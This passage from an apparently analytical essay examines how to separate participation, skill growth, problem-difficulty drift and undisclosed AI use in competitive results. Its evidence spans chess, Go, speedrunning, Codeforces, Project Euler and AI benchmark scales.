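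Molas also resampled, and found that in about 92% of countries the gap between the top man and the top woman was within the range expected by chance. This only weakly supports the participation explanation, because the chance range is so wide in a country with few female players that almost any gap would fit. Molas reports that the real gap was larger than expected in most countries. If the numbers of male and female players were the whole explanation, the gap should be larger than expected in some countries and smaller in others, with no consistent direction.

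Group size can't explain a difference in averages, and Chassy found a 197-point difference between the averages of active men and women. The women were also about eleven years younger on average. Chabris and Glickman (2006), in *Sex Differences in Intellectual Performance*, followed more than 250,000 tournament players over 13 years. Boys and girls who started at the same level improved and dropped out at equal rates, but boys entered in larger numbers and at higher levels. The participation calculation is therefore wrong to assume that the two groups are random draws from one pool.

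The chess studies suggest that differences in participation can explain most of a gap between top performers, but their estimates range from two thirds of the gap to nearly all of it. Correcting solve times for participation will be at least as uncertain, because the people who join a contest in its eighth year may differ from those who joined in its first.

The best result can depend as much on how widely competitors vary as on how many there are. *Anyone for chess?* (2026) models the top ratings of 14,671 men and 753 women and argues that even small differences in variance may explain gaps among the very best. The same is true of solve times. If *σ* rises from 1 to 1.1 while the typical time and the number of people stay the same, the fastest time among 100 people falls by 22%.

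### Correcting for the size of the field

Organisers could publish how many people submitted anything for each problem in its first hours. That count is much closer to the effective number of competitors than the number of accounts is.

With a count like that, a researcher can compare results at the same fraction of the field instead of the same place. If the field is five times as large in 2023 as in 2017, hundredth place in 2023 corresponds to twentieth in 2017, so the comparison works even when a leaderboard lists only the top hundred. Comparing medians is the same method with the fraction set at one half.

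Comparing times at the same fraction of the field overcorrects for growth when the newcomers are slow. If 100,000 casual users join a contest, the median time rises and the top 0.1% extends to lower places, although nobody has slowed down. Comparing the same place is right if none of the newcomers is fast, and comparing the same fraction is right if they are similar to the existing competitors. Most cases fall between these two, so researchers should calculate both. If times fell on both measures, growth in numbers can't fully explain the drop unless the newcomers were better than the existing competitors.

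Tracking the same people every year removes the problem, because the number of competitors never changes. The group must be chosen from those who entered in the first year, whether or not they kept doing well. jvanelteren tracked the combined points of people who had scored in all nine years up to 2023, which leaves out everyone who faded or quit. The group's times would be more useful than its points, which also fall when rivals get faster. But people who compete every year also get more practice, and their times include any improvement from it.

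## How human competitors improve over time

Competitors were improving long before they had AI tools, so some fall in solve times is normal. Estimating AI's effect requires subtracting that improvement first, which is difficult because most competition records don't measure skill directly.

### Records that fall without AI

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible under rules agreed on by their community. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,731 world records in 25 categories of run. These were all the categories with at least 50 records among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com. The data end in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Runners in a category all play the same game, so record times can't have fallen because the game got easier.

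Each new record tends to improve on the last by less than the one before did. If *R_t* is the *t*-th record in a category, the model is

```
log log(R_t / R_(t+1)) = α + β log t + noise
```

This is a power law, so the typical improvement, on a log scale, is proportional to *t* raised to the power *β*. Over the first 50 records, *α* averages −2.48 and *β* averages −0.93. With these values, the first improvement on a record typically cuts the time by about 8%, the tenth by about 1%, and the fiftieth by about 0.2%.

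Ten records are too few to estimate a category's *α* and *β* well, so Erdil and Sevilla used a random-effects model. It gives each category its own values but assumes that they all come from one bell curve, which lets data from other categories improve the estimates for a category with few records. They fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and forecast the 1,481 improvements that followed. The average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for predicting no change. On a measure that gives large misses more weight, the model was only 4% better than predicting no change, because neither method could predict the few big jumps.

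That test favored the model because every case in it was an improvement, so predicting no change was always wrong. In a fairer test, Erdil and Sevilla predicted what the record would be eight weeks later, when it might not have changed. To do this, they added a model of the time between records and fitted each category separately. Their predictions had an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for predicting no change.

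The time between records also provides evidence about participation. Suppose runners never improve and make attempts at a steady rate. If the record is faster than 90% of attempts, beating it takes about ten more attempts. The new record will be faster than about 95% of attempts, so beating that one takes about twenty. More exactly, the wait should grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. In the real data, the waits stay roughly constant or grow slowly, so either the number of attempts grew exponentially or the runners got better.

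We can't tell which from the records, even though the difficulty is fixed. Erdil and Sevilla point out that a model can fit any falling series if the modeler is free to choose both the rate of attempts and the distribution they come from. A few categories also switched suddenly from slow to fast progress, which the model doesn't explain. Because this happened before chatbots existed, a sudden speed-up in human times is by itself weak evidence of AI involvement.

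### The same model on AI benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla then applied the model to machine-learning benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. They collected 1,552 records set on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They measured improvements in the log odds of an error rather than percentages, because benchmark scores have a maximum. On that scale, cutting errors from 10% to 5% counts about as much as cutting them from 2% to 1%.

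They held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for predicting no improvement, though here too the test included only cases where an improvement had occurred. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially did nearly as well (10.8%), so the benchmark data don't establish a power law.

The conclusion that benchmarks were far from saturation depends on *β*. The record approaches a limit only if *β* is below −1, because the improvements then shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. For speedruns, *β* is close to −1. For benchmarks, it was about −0.57, so improvements were shrinking slowly and the error rate showed no sign of approaching a lower limit. Under the model, about one improvement in fifty would be more than seven times the expected size.

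The selection of benchmarks favoured this conclusion. The fit included only benchmarks with at least four successive best results, so it would have excluded one that a single strong system had nearly solved.

Later results support the claim that AI systems had room to improve. The systems have since got full marks at the IMO, and Artificial Analysis has retired several competition-based tests. Those tests weren't among the 435 benchmarks, so these results don't test the benchmark model directly. They do show that "far from saturation" implies little about timing. The benchmark model counts improvements instead of years, so a test that is far from saturation can still reach it soon if improvements come quickly.

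### Judging chess players by their moves

Chess ratings are relative, like those on Codeforces. But every move is also recorded, and a strong program can evaluate each one regardless of who won, which gives far more data than results alone. A professional may play 50 games in a year, which Regan (2012) estimates contain about 1,500 important decisions.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used this to test whether ratings had inflated. For each position, they had the chess program Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 legal moves. Choosing the best move is impressive if all the others lose, and much less so if five moves are equally good. Their model therefore uses the values of all the moves:

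```
y_i = exp(−(δ_i / s)^c)
p_i = p_0^(1 / y_i),      with all the p_i adding up to 1
```

Here *δ_i* is how much worse move *i* is than the best move, in pawns, after an adjustment that shrinks differences when one side is well ahead. The player chooses move *i* with probability *p_i* and the best move with probability *p_0*. The parameter *s* is the player's sensitivity, and a player with a small *s* notices small differences between moves. The parameter *c* measures how consistently the player avoids bad moves.

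Suppose a player has only two legal moves, and one is 0.3 pawns worse than the other. With the values fitted to players rated 2,500, the model predicts a 78% chance that the player chooses the better move. With the values fitted to players rated 1,600, the chance is 71%. This difference is small for a single move but easy to measure over thousands of moves.

Regan and Haworth fitted the model to games in which both players had nearly the same rating, usually within ten points of a round number. The table gives the fitted sensitivity in three periods (lower is better):

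| Rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| 2,500 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 2,400 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 2,300 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.111 |

Players rated 2,500 played nearly as well in 1976 as in 2009, so there was little or no rating inflation. In the 1970s only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings above 2,700, but by the 2000s there were usually thirty or more such players, so the top of the game did get stronger. Comparing the quality of play at the same rating in different years separates a change in skill from a drift in the rating scale, but it doesn't show whether better training or a larger pool of players produced the extra grandmasters.

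The program was also not very reliable for judging the best players. Regan and Haworth estimate that it played at a level of about 2,650 to 2,700 at the search depth they used. Later engines are much stronger, but results from different engines aren't interchangeable. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 4B*, a set of course notes on the current version of the method, explains that the method needs a separate calibration for every engine and engine version.

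*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) used Stockfish 16, a chess engine rated about 700 points above the best human, to score 11.6 million decisions from the games of the top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors of each year from 1985 to 2021. The top players mostly improved steadily, with no distinct jump. The juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when home computers, strong chess programs and the internet were all spreading. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s brought no clear gain, and top players and juniors played worse in 2020 and 2021.

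The top players' accuracy rose along with the strength of the best available program (a correlation of 0.75). This is poor evidence that programs caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. The top 20 were also different people each year. If the number of serious players grew, the top 20 would have improved even if nobody trained any better, because they were drawn from a larger group.

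### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, it is much clearer when players improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, to simulate 10,000 game patterns. They compared the win rate after the human's move with that after the program's best move. The smaller the loss in win rate, the higher the move's score.

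The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. Shin and colleagues adjusted for differences between players, so the rise wasn't simply due to stronger players replacing weaker ones, which could explain an improvement in a yearly top 20.

Players might simply have memorised the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

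- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched the program's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every earlier sequence in the data, but moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line. These improved too.

Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole rise. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, though, so it provides little evidence about the endgame.

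Using an AI program as the judge creates a further problem. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match those of an algorithm like AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Players who picked up the preferences of KataGo, a similar program, would score better when it is the judge, even on choices that make no practical difference between two humans. But KataGo is so much stronger than people that playing more like it is probably mostly an improvement.

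A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out the effects of other changes in professional Go around 2016. Bilalić and colleagues summarise a natural experiment that helps separate these effects from those of AI. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. They also cite Choi and others, who found that move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release, and by two points in under two years. Training with AI can evidently raise professionals' skill quite quickly.

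It is less clear why chess shows no similar jump. One likely reason is that Go players got their first superhuman program all at once, whereas chess programs overtook the best humans gradually in the early 2000s, so chess professionals had already trained with superhuman programs for years when the neural networks arrived.

### AI as a trainer and AI as a player

The Go players had learned from AI and then, assuming they followed the rules, played without it. In the accounting identity for solve times, their improvement counts as skill rather than help from AI. A contestant who pastes a problem into a chatbot during a contest gets help but may learn nothing. Skill and help from AI can shorten the recorded time by the same amount, but only skill remains when the AI is unavailable.

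Chess computers provide the longest record of the training effect. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses the fact that these machines reached different countries at different times. Shops in Western Europe sold them from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had to wait until after 1989, a delay that INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game* attributes to microchip shortages. The published study covers more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, and an earlier draft used a larger sample with games from 1970 to 2000.

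Western players improved from 1977, and Soviet players partly caught up from 1989. The Soviet result is weak evidence by itself, because the fall of the Iron Curtain also changed whom Soviet players could meet and where they could travel.

The early machines were more useful opponents for someone playing White, which allows a better test of whether they caused the improvement. If the machines were the cause, players should have gained more with White than with Black, and they did. More travel or better coaching would not obviously have favoured one colour.

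The gains were also limited to players weaker than the machines available at the time. They were larger for people with few chess events nearby, which fits the idea that the computer replaced a missing human partner. But players with access to computers became worse at punishing an opponent's blunders. Machines don't make careless mistakes from fatigue, so these players had less practice at spotting them.

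Song Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* estimates the average gain from chess computers at roughly 11 Elo points a year. If players kept gaining at that rate for five years, one who trained with a computer would score about 58% against an otherwise identical player who didn't.

A chatbot can do a learner's practice for them more easily than a chess computer can. In an experiment by Bastani and others, which Yao cites, access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised high-school students' practice grades in mathematics by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. The same technology can therefore improve people's skills or hinder them, depending on how people use it.

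### Practice records on Codeforces

Yao looked for both effects in the practice logs of 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,480 appeared on the rosters of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, both of which hold supervised finals. The other 7,939 had reached a rating of at least 1,400.

Codeforces doesn't record whether a user had help from AI, so Yao built an indirect measure from three habits:

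- solving more problems on the first attempt
- needing fewer attempts per solved problem
- making fewer quick retries, meaning a new attempt within 30 minutes of a wrong one

Someone who submits code from a chatbot might show this pattern, since chatbot code often works on the first try and is hard for the user to fix when it doesn't. Yao combined the three habits into one score, the "AI-prompt signature".

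Users who entered rated contests after the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out in June 2021 did move towards the signature. Relative to users who started in 2015–2018, their share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Their typical number of attempts fell by about a third of an attempt, from a baseline of 1.9. Quick retries fell by 1.9 percentage points, but this fall becomes a rise without an adjustment for how much people practised.

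The timing of the shift does not fit well with AI as the cause. Neither newer nor established users changed abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and established users moved slightly away from the signature. When Yao compared users at the same stage of their careers, those who had started between 2019 and Copilot's launch looked the same as those who started later. The difference between the newest and oldest groups was also largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where AI should have been most able to give a correct first answer. Beginners gaining experience, or a gradual change in how people practise, could explain much of the shift.

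For the 6,690 users who stayed active, Yao next compared each user's average rating before and after ChatGPT's release. Among users on neither roster, ratings rose about 18 points less for each additional standard deviation of signature strength. That difference is roughly 6% of the average gain of 300 points. Among roster members, signature strength had no clear association with rating gains.

The 18-point loss is only relative to other users. The contests were unproctored, so a user who learned less because of AI might not have lost rating points if they also used AI during the contests.

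The contrast between the two groups is fragile. Its p-value is 0.048, and 43% of roster members failed the activity requirement, compared with 34% of the others. Under worst-case assumptions about this imbalance, the contrast shrinks almost to zero. With the loosest activity requirement, roster members with a stronger signature also gained significantly less. The association disappeared among users who had ever reached a rating of 1,800.

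Among ICPC finalists, the association was in the opposite direction. Yao studied 444 contestants at the 2023 to 2025 finals, where they couldn't use AI. Among those who had started after Copilot's launch, a larger shift towards the signature during practice was associated with a higher team score (p = 0.055). A shift one standard deviation larger corresponded to about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8. This group had only 67 people, and three contestants share each team score. The comparison with finalists who started before 2019 gave a p-value of 0.028, but a more cautious calculation of the uncertainty gave 0.18.

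Yao attributes this to supervised qualifying rounds, which filter out people who let AI do their practice but not those who learn from it. Among the people who qualify, more AI-style practice is therefore associated with more skill.

This is plausible, but the study doesn't establish cause and effect, as Yao acknowledges. Nobody assigned users to practise with AI or observed which of them did. Roster members also have coaches, team-mates and organised training, which could remove the link between practice habits and rating even without any filtering.

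The two findings also answer different questions. Yao compared the strength of the signature between people in the open pool, but measured how much each person's own habits had changed among the finalists. When Yao applied the second measure to the open pool, the negative association disappeared. Codeforces users whose practice moved towards the signature gained no less than anyone else.

The study is therefore weak evidence about how much AI has changed programmers' skill. It is more useful as a warning that practice logs don't show who is learning, even when they contain millions of submissions.

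### Correcting for skill without a record of moves

Unlike a chess game's list of moves, the records of hacking and programming contests include few of a competitor's decisions. They usually show when the competitor succeeded and sometimes the failed attempts. Time alone is a poor substitute for decision quality. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* found that chess players' slower moves tend to be worse, even after adjusting for time pressure and several measures of how complex the position was, probably because people slow down when they find a position hard. In a contest, a long solve time can likewise mean a hard problem or a weak competitor.

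A correction for skill in these fields, like one for participation, should follow a fixed group of people and account for those who leave. In Yao's data, users who failed the activity requirement started with higher ratings and gained only 92 points on average, while those who met it gained 300. A study that followed only the users who met the requirement would have greatly overstated how fast people improve.

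The problems also need a known difficulty, and at least some results must come from supervised contests. Without supervised results, the measure of skill would include the AI help that the researcher wants to isolate.

Suppose solve times on a site fell by 40% over three years, while the same competitors got 7% faster each year in supervised tests, or 20% over the period. Dividing 0.60 by 0.80 gives 0.75, so other causes, including AI use during contests, account for a 25% fall. But some of those competitors may have got faster by training with AI, and this calculation counts that improvement as ordinary skill.

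Using the rate of improvement from before AI tools existed would avoid that. If it was 4% a year, skill accounts for a fall of about 12%, and 32% is left to explain. This remainder includes any gains from training with AI and from anything else that changed how fast people learn. The estimate also depends on the old rate having continued, which is doubtful because the pace of improvement in some speedrunning categories has changed suddenly.

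The correction based on supervised results is the better choice for estimating how much AI did during the contest. Estimating AI's total effect on competitors requires the correction based on the earlier trend, which gives a much less certain result.

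## How problem difficulty shifts and how to hold it fixed

Correcting for skill requires problems of known difficulty. But most contests set new problems every year for a partly new group of contestants, so the results alone can't show how hard the problems were.

### Why the results can't settle it

The Rasch model, which examiners use to analyse tests, gives each competitor an ability *θ* and each problem a difficulty *b*:

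```
P(solve) = σ(θ − b),      where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

This is the Elo formula in other units, with one unit equal to about 174 rating points. Only the difference between *θ* and *b* affects the result, so adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, as *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) explains. Within one exam this is harmless, because the examiner can pick a zero point, for example by making the difficulties add up to zero. But two separate exams each have their own zero point, and the offset between them is unknown.

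Suppose a contest sets three problems in each of two years, with no problems or people in common. The average competitor's chances of solving them are 73%, 50% and 27% in the first year, and 82%, 62% and 38% in the second. If we set the average ability in the first year to 0, that year's difficulties are −1, 0 and 1. At least four accounts of the second year are possible:

| What happened | Average ability in year two | Difficulties in year two | Predicted chances |
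|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors improved | 0.5 | −1, 0, 1 | 82%, 62%, 38% |
| Problems got easier | 0 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 82%, 62%, 38% |
| Competitors improved a lot and problems got harder | 1 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 82%, 62%, 38% |
| Competitors got worse and problems got much easier | −0.5 | −2, −1, 0 | 82%, 62%, 38% |

More competitors would make the percentages more precise, but all four accounts would still fit them. Solve times are ambiguous in the same way, since a recorded time would halve whether the competitor was twice as fast or the problem took half as long.

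Choosing between the accounts requires assuming that something stayed the same. For the 2021 and 2022 IMO papers, it was reasonable to assume that the average ability of about 600 students barely changed in a year. Over ten years, the same assumption would rule out the improvement that researchers want to measure.

### Repeated problems and returning people

One solution is to link two tests by repeating some problems, called anchors. If an anchor is as hard as before and more people solve it, the competitors must have improved.

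Using a leaked problem as an anchor gives the wrong answer. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which two groups answer the same five questions. Three are equally hard for both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 units. In a contest, this could happen if some of the second year's competitors had already seen those two problems. An analyst who uses the fifth question as the anchor will overstate the second group's ability by 0.8 units, or about 139 rating points, and the three unchanged questions will seem to have become 0.8 units harder. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the data, because the correct and mistaken explanations predict exactly the same answers.

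Using all five questions is safer. The analyst can choose the shift in ability that minimises the sum of the absolute changes in difficulty. This sets the median change to zero, which is correct here because three of the five questions didn't change, but would be wrong if three had leaked. Comparing questions in pairs can show that one became easier relative to another, but not which one changed, and it misses a leak that affects every question equally. Contest problems are likely to leak all at once, since organisers usually publish them.

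Returning competitors can also link the difficulty of two years' problems if their ability hasn't changed, but people learn. Suppose their log-odds of solving a problem rise by 0.5 from one year to the next. If practice raised their ability by 0.3 units, the problems became only 0.2 units easier, but someone who assumed no learning would put the change at 0.5. This error can be large. The active Codeforces users in Yao's study gained an average of 300 rating points, or about 1.7 units.

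Codeforces links its rounds through returning competitors, whose ratings carry over from one round to the next. The difficulty ratings of its problems therefore drift down as the pool improves. If everyone has improved by 100 points in five years, a new problem as hard as an old one gets a rating 100 points lower.

### Setters, experts and Project Euler's new measure

Problem setters can rate difficulty before release, so their ratings can't depend on how competitors did. But a setter used to strong competitors may label a problem "Medium" when an earlier setter would have labelled it "Hard". If setters' standards rise as fast as competitors' skill, solve times within each label will stay flat and hide the improvement.

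Outside experts can also rate problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US IMO team, created the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS) to rate individual olympiad problems. Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024), says in *MOHS was a mistake* that he made the scale partly for the pun on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness and partly to help beginners and coaches find suitable practice problems. He also says his students think especially unclearly when they argue about difficulty.

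Epoch AI combined MOHS with a second scale to sort problems from several mathematics contests into difficulty classes. The second scale rates whole contests instead of individual problems, so Epoch put the first three problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination in class 2 and the last two in class 6. Such classes are useful for comparing AI models, but they can't reveal difficulty drift because they rest on the assumption that problems in a given position are always about equally hard.

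Other organisers estimate difficulty from the results. Until July 2026, Project Euler based its difficulty ratings heavily on the times of the fastest solvers. AI use and cheating had made those times unreliable. Project Euler also found that the times were biased for certain types of problems, so they would have measured difficulty unevenly even without AI use or cheating.

The site replaced this measure with a combination of three others, which it calls dynamic rating, demographic solves and team ratings, but its announcement doesn't include their formulas. Each problem's page now shows the percentage of members at each rank who have solved it and the mean completion time of the most skilled solvers. The ranks have fixed sizes, from 100 "Spheres" at the top to 21,600 "Tetrahedrons" at the bottom.

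Project Euler warned members of "seismic shifts in either direction", with some problems formerly rated hard moving down and others rising sharply, but it gave no figures for the size of the shifts. It has more confidence in the new measures because they generally agree, but they could still share an error. For instance, if many members used AI on the same problem, it might look easier on all three measures. A fixed-size group such as the top 100 is also a relative standard, since the top 100 members in 2030 may be stronger than those today. The new ratings may therefore order problems better without showing whether new problems are harder than old ones.

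The change also affects research that used the old data. Holmes and Schmitt published their study ten days before the announcement, and every human time in it is an average of the five fastest times. If those averages are too short for one type of problem, those problems look easier than they are, and an AI system that fails them gets too short a time horizon.

### A frozen model in every contest

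An AI model whose weights, settings and tools stay the same has a fixed ability, unlike a returning competitor, who can learn between contests. Researchers could enter such a model in every contest, with several attempts at each problem, and treat a fall in its solve rate as a sign that the problems had become harder. They would need their own copy of the model, because companies change and withdraw the models they host.

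The model must also be neither too weak nor too strong. On *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a set of 584 problems from before late April 2025, none of the 20 models in the main results solved any problem rated above 3,000. Their results could not have shown whether the hardest problems were getting harder. The best models of late 2026 are too strong for many contests, where they solve nearly everything. A panel of frozen models of different strengths would cover a wider range of problem difficulty.

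Memorisation is another risk, as an early test shows. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave language models 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a programming contest for school students. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them with one attempt at each, but every model scored zero on 36 problems released after the models' training data ended.

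Shi and colleagues write that USACO problems are "well known to increase in difficulty every year". They give no data for this, and name harder problems, missing training data and the small sample as likely reasons for the models' zero scores on the 36 problems. Chance alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4's score, because at its earlier success rate it would have failed all 36 only about 4% of the time. The weaker models' zeros are weak evidence, because those models had solved very few problems before. The test can't separate harder problems from problems that GPT-4 hadn't seen, so the claim that USACO gets harder each year rests mainly on the contest's reputation among competitors.

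The claim is plausible, though, because organisers have a reason to set harder problems as students improve. If difficulty rose exactly as fast as ability, scores would stay the same from year to year.

A frozen model also measures difficulty for AI, which can change when difficulty for people doesn't. If setters replace a routine problem with one that people find equally hard but that requires a trick language models tend to miss, the model's solve rate falls. This is an example of what Wallin and Huang call differential item functioning, in which two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering the same question correctly.

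### Falling ratings on Codeforces

The same concern applies when model ratings fall on Codeforces. *LiveCodeBench Pro* tracked o3-mini, o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro over recent contests and found that all three ratings dropped sharply. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2,300 to around 1,900. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points in a few rounds and ended near 1,400.

Harder problems alone can't explain this, because the benchmark's ratings already account for each problem's official difficulty. If a problem is harder for everyone, fewer people solve it, its official rating goes up, and a model's rating drops little when it fails. The models must have done worse relative to the human contestants.

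One possible explanation, according to *LiveCodeBench Pro*, is that setters had begun to choose problems that exploit the weaknesses of AI models, to limit the effect of cheating with them. The paper also mentions natural changes in contest style. Most models were weak at game theory and other problems that depend on spotting a fresh idea, with ratings below 1,500. On interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge, o4-mini-high rated about 1,500, compared with 2,116 overall. A shift towards such problems could lower a model's rating by hundreds of points.

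However, setters can't have tested their problems on o4-mini-high itself, because OpenAI released it on 16 April 2025, nine days before the benchmark's last problems. If they were trying to defeat AI, they must have relied on weaknesses that o4-mini-high shared with earlier models.

Alternatively, human rivals may have been using AI. More of them would then solve a given problem, its official rating would be lower, and a model would get less credit for solving it. In *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants*, the Codeforces user SirOcylder (2025) describes such a case in Codeforces Global Round 29, where many accounts that otherwise struggled solved a hard mathematical problem and honest contestants dropped down the standings. This is one frustrated contestant's account of a round held months after the benchmark's data end, so it shows how the effect could work but not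 that it caused the earlier fall.

We can estimate how much AI use this explanation requires. If a problem would be rated 2,200 without AI use, a contestant rated 1,800 has about a 9% chance of solving it unaided. For the official rating to fall to 1,800, contestants at that level would need a 50% chance. If the AI tool always solves the problem, about 45% of them would have to use it.

Even that wouldn't lower the model's rating by the full 400 points. AI tools lower the ratings of problems that AI can solve, but have little effect on the ratings of problems it fails. Suppose a model solves the 2,200 problem and fails one rated 2,400. The rating that best fits these results is 2,300, halfway between the two. If the solved problem's rating drops to 1,800, the model's drops to 2,100. Cheating by nearly half the contestants at that level would then explain a drop of 200 points, about half of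 o4-mini-high's drop.

Two less interesting causes could also have contributed to the fall. The models' ratings varied greatly between types of contest:

| Type of Codeforces round | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Educational | 2,235 | 1,838 |
| Division 2 | 2,174 | 1,433 |
| Division 1 | 2,040 | 1,402 |
| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | 1,840 | 1,580 |

Moving from Educational rounds would lower o4-mini-high's rating by 395 points if the move were to combined rounds, and Gemini's by 436 if it were to Division 1. If the later contests included more of the round types on which models do badly, the models' ratings would have fallen even if setters had not changed how they work.

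Chance also affects ratings. If a model with a true rating of 2,100 attempts a round of six problems rated from 800 to 2,800 in steps of 400, it will almost certainly solve the easiest and fail the hardest, so only the two or three in between carry much information. By the benchmark's formula, a rating from that one round has a standard error of about 260 points, before the prior reduces it. The difference between ratings from two such rounds has a standard error of about 370 points. Measuring the fall from the highest rating makes it look larger still.

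*LiveCodeBench Pro* notes that human contestants rarely lose so many points. But a human's official rating carries over between rounds and therefore changes slowly, so the comparison is fair only if the models' ratings were averaged in a similar way.

Memorisation may have contributed to the fall in Gemini's rating. Its training data run to January 2025, so it could have seen many of the earlier problems. Memorisation explains the falls for o3-mini and o4-mini-high less well. Their training data end in September 2023 and May 2024, and their ratings should have dropped soon after those dates if memorisation were the main cause.

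Problems written to be hard for AI are a plausible cause of part of the fall, and a more plausible main cause than rivals using AI. But both explanations need to be checked first by comparing rounds of the same type. The models' raw solve rates would then help to separate the two. If rivals were using AI and the problems hadn't changed, a frozen model would solve as many as before, and only the official difficulty ratings would be lower. If setters were targeting AI, the model would solve fewer. The benchmark's expert labels would allow a further check, because targeting should have raised the share of problems that are awkward for models.

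### Joining many tests into one scale

Researchers who compare AI models over several years also have tests of unknown difficulty, and most of those tests become saturated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many tests into one scale by using the models as returning competitors that don't learn. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

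```
score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))
```

*C_m* is the model's capability and *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α_b* depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 90% on the older one and 20% on the newer one, which makes the newer one about 3.6 units harder. Model B takes only the newer one and scores 70%. That puts it 4.4 units above the older benchmark's difficulty, so the formula predicts a score of about 99% on the older benchmark. Model A links the two benchmarks because it took both, so no single model has to take every test.

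Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To ensure enough overlap, they kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty still doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This choice does not affect which model is ahead.

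On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45–0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method doesn't assume that capability rises steadily with time or computing power, so the trend isn't a result of that assumption. The data also suggest that the pace roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories without one.

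The main assumption is that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well on average, but not for every skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software-engineering benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The difficulty of new benchmarks is also hard to estimate. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a very hard test and an extremely hard one produce almost the same results, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Test conditions also differ among the scores taken from outside sources, so a "frozen" model may have had better tools on one benchmark than on another.

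The same method could put human contests from different years on one scale. Each year's contest would be a benchmark, and a panel of frozen models would take every contest. With the difficulties fixed, changes in human results would show how much better the contestants had become, with or without AI help. Models from different companies would be better for the panel, since they are less likely to share every weakness.

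The scale would still be wrong if setters made problems harder for AI alone. Suppose every frozen model's log-odds of solving a problem fell by 0.5, while people did as well as before. The problems would appear 0.5 units harder and the contestants 0.5 units better, a gain of about 87 rating points. A researcher looking for hidden AI use could mistake that gain for evidence of it, even if nobody had used AI.

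## Undisclosed AI use in human results

Hidden AI use is hard to measure, but at least one site, Project Euler, has removed its tables of fastest solvers because of it. The site explained in a notice of 3 July 2026 that cheats and members using generative AI had increasingly polluted the data. The notice gives no date for the removal, but the tables probably came down between mid-April and the beginning of July 2026, because Holmes and Schmitt used the fifty fastest times for each of problems 943 to 992, the last of which came out on 11 April 2026.

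Project Euler still records when each member solves a problem, and since August 2026 members of the same group can see one another's times. A new team of moderators can look at the profiles of members with suspicious solving patterns. But the site has not estimated how many of the old times involved AI, so researchers with copies of the tables don't know how to correct them.

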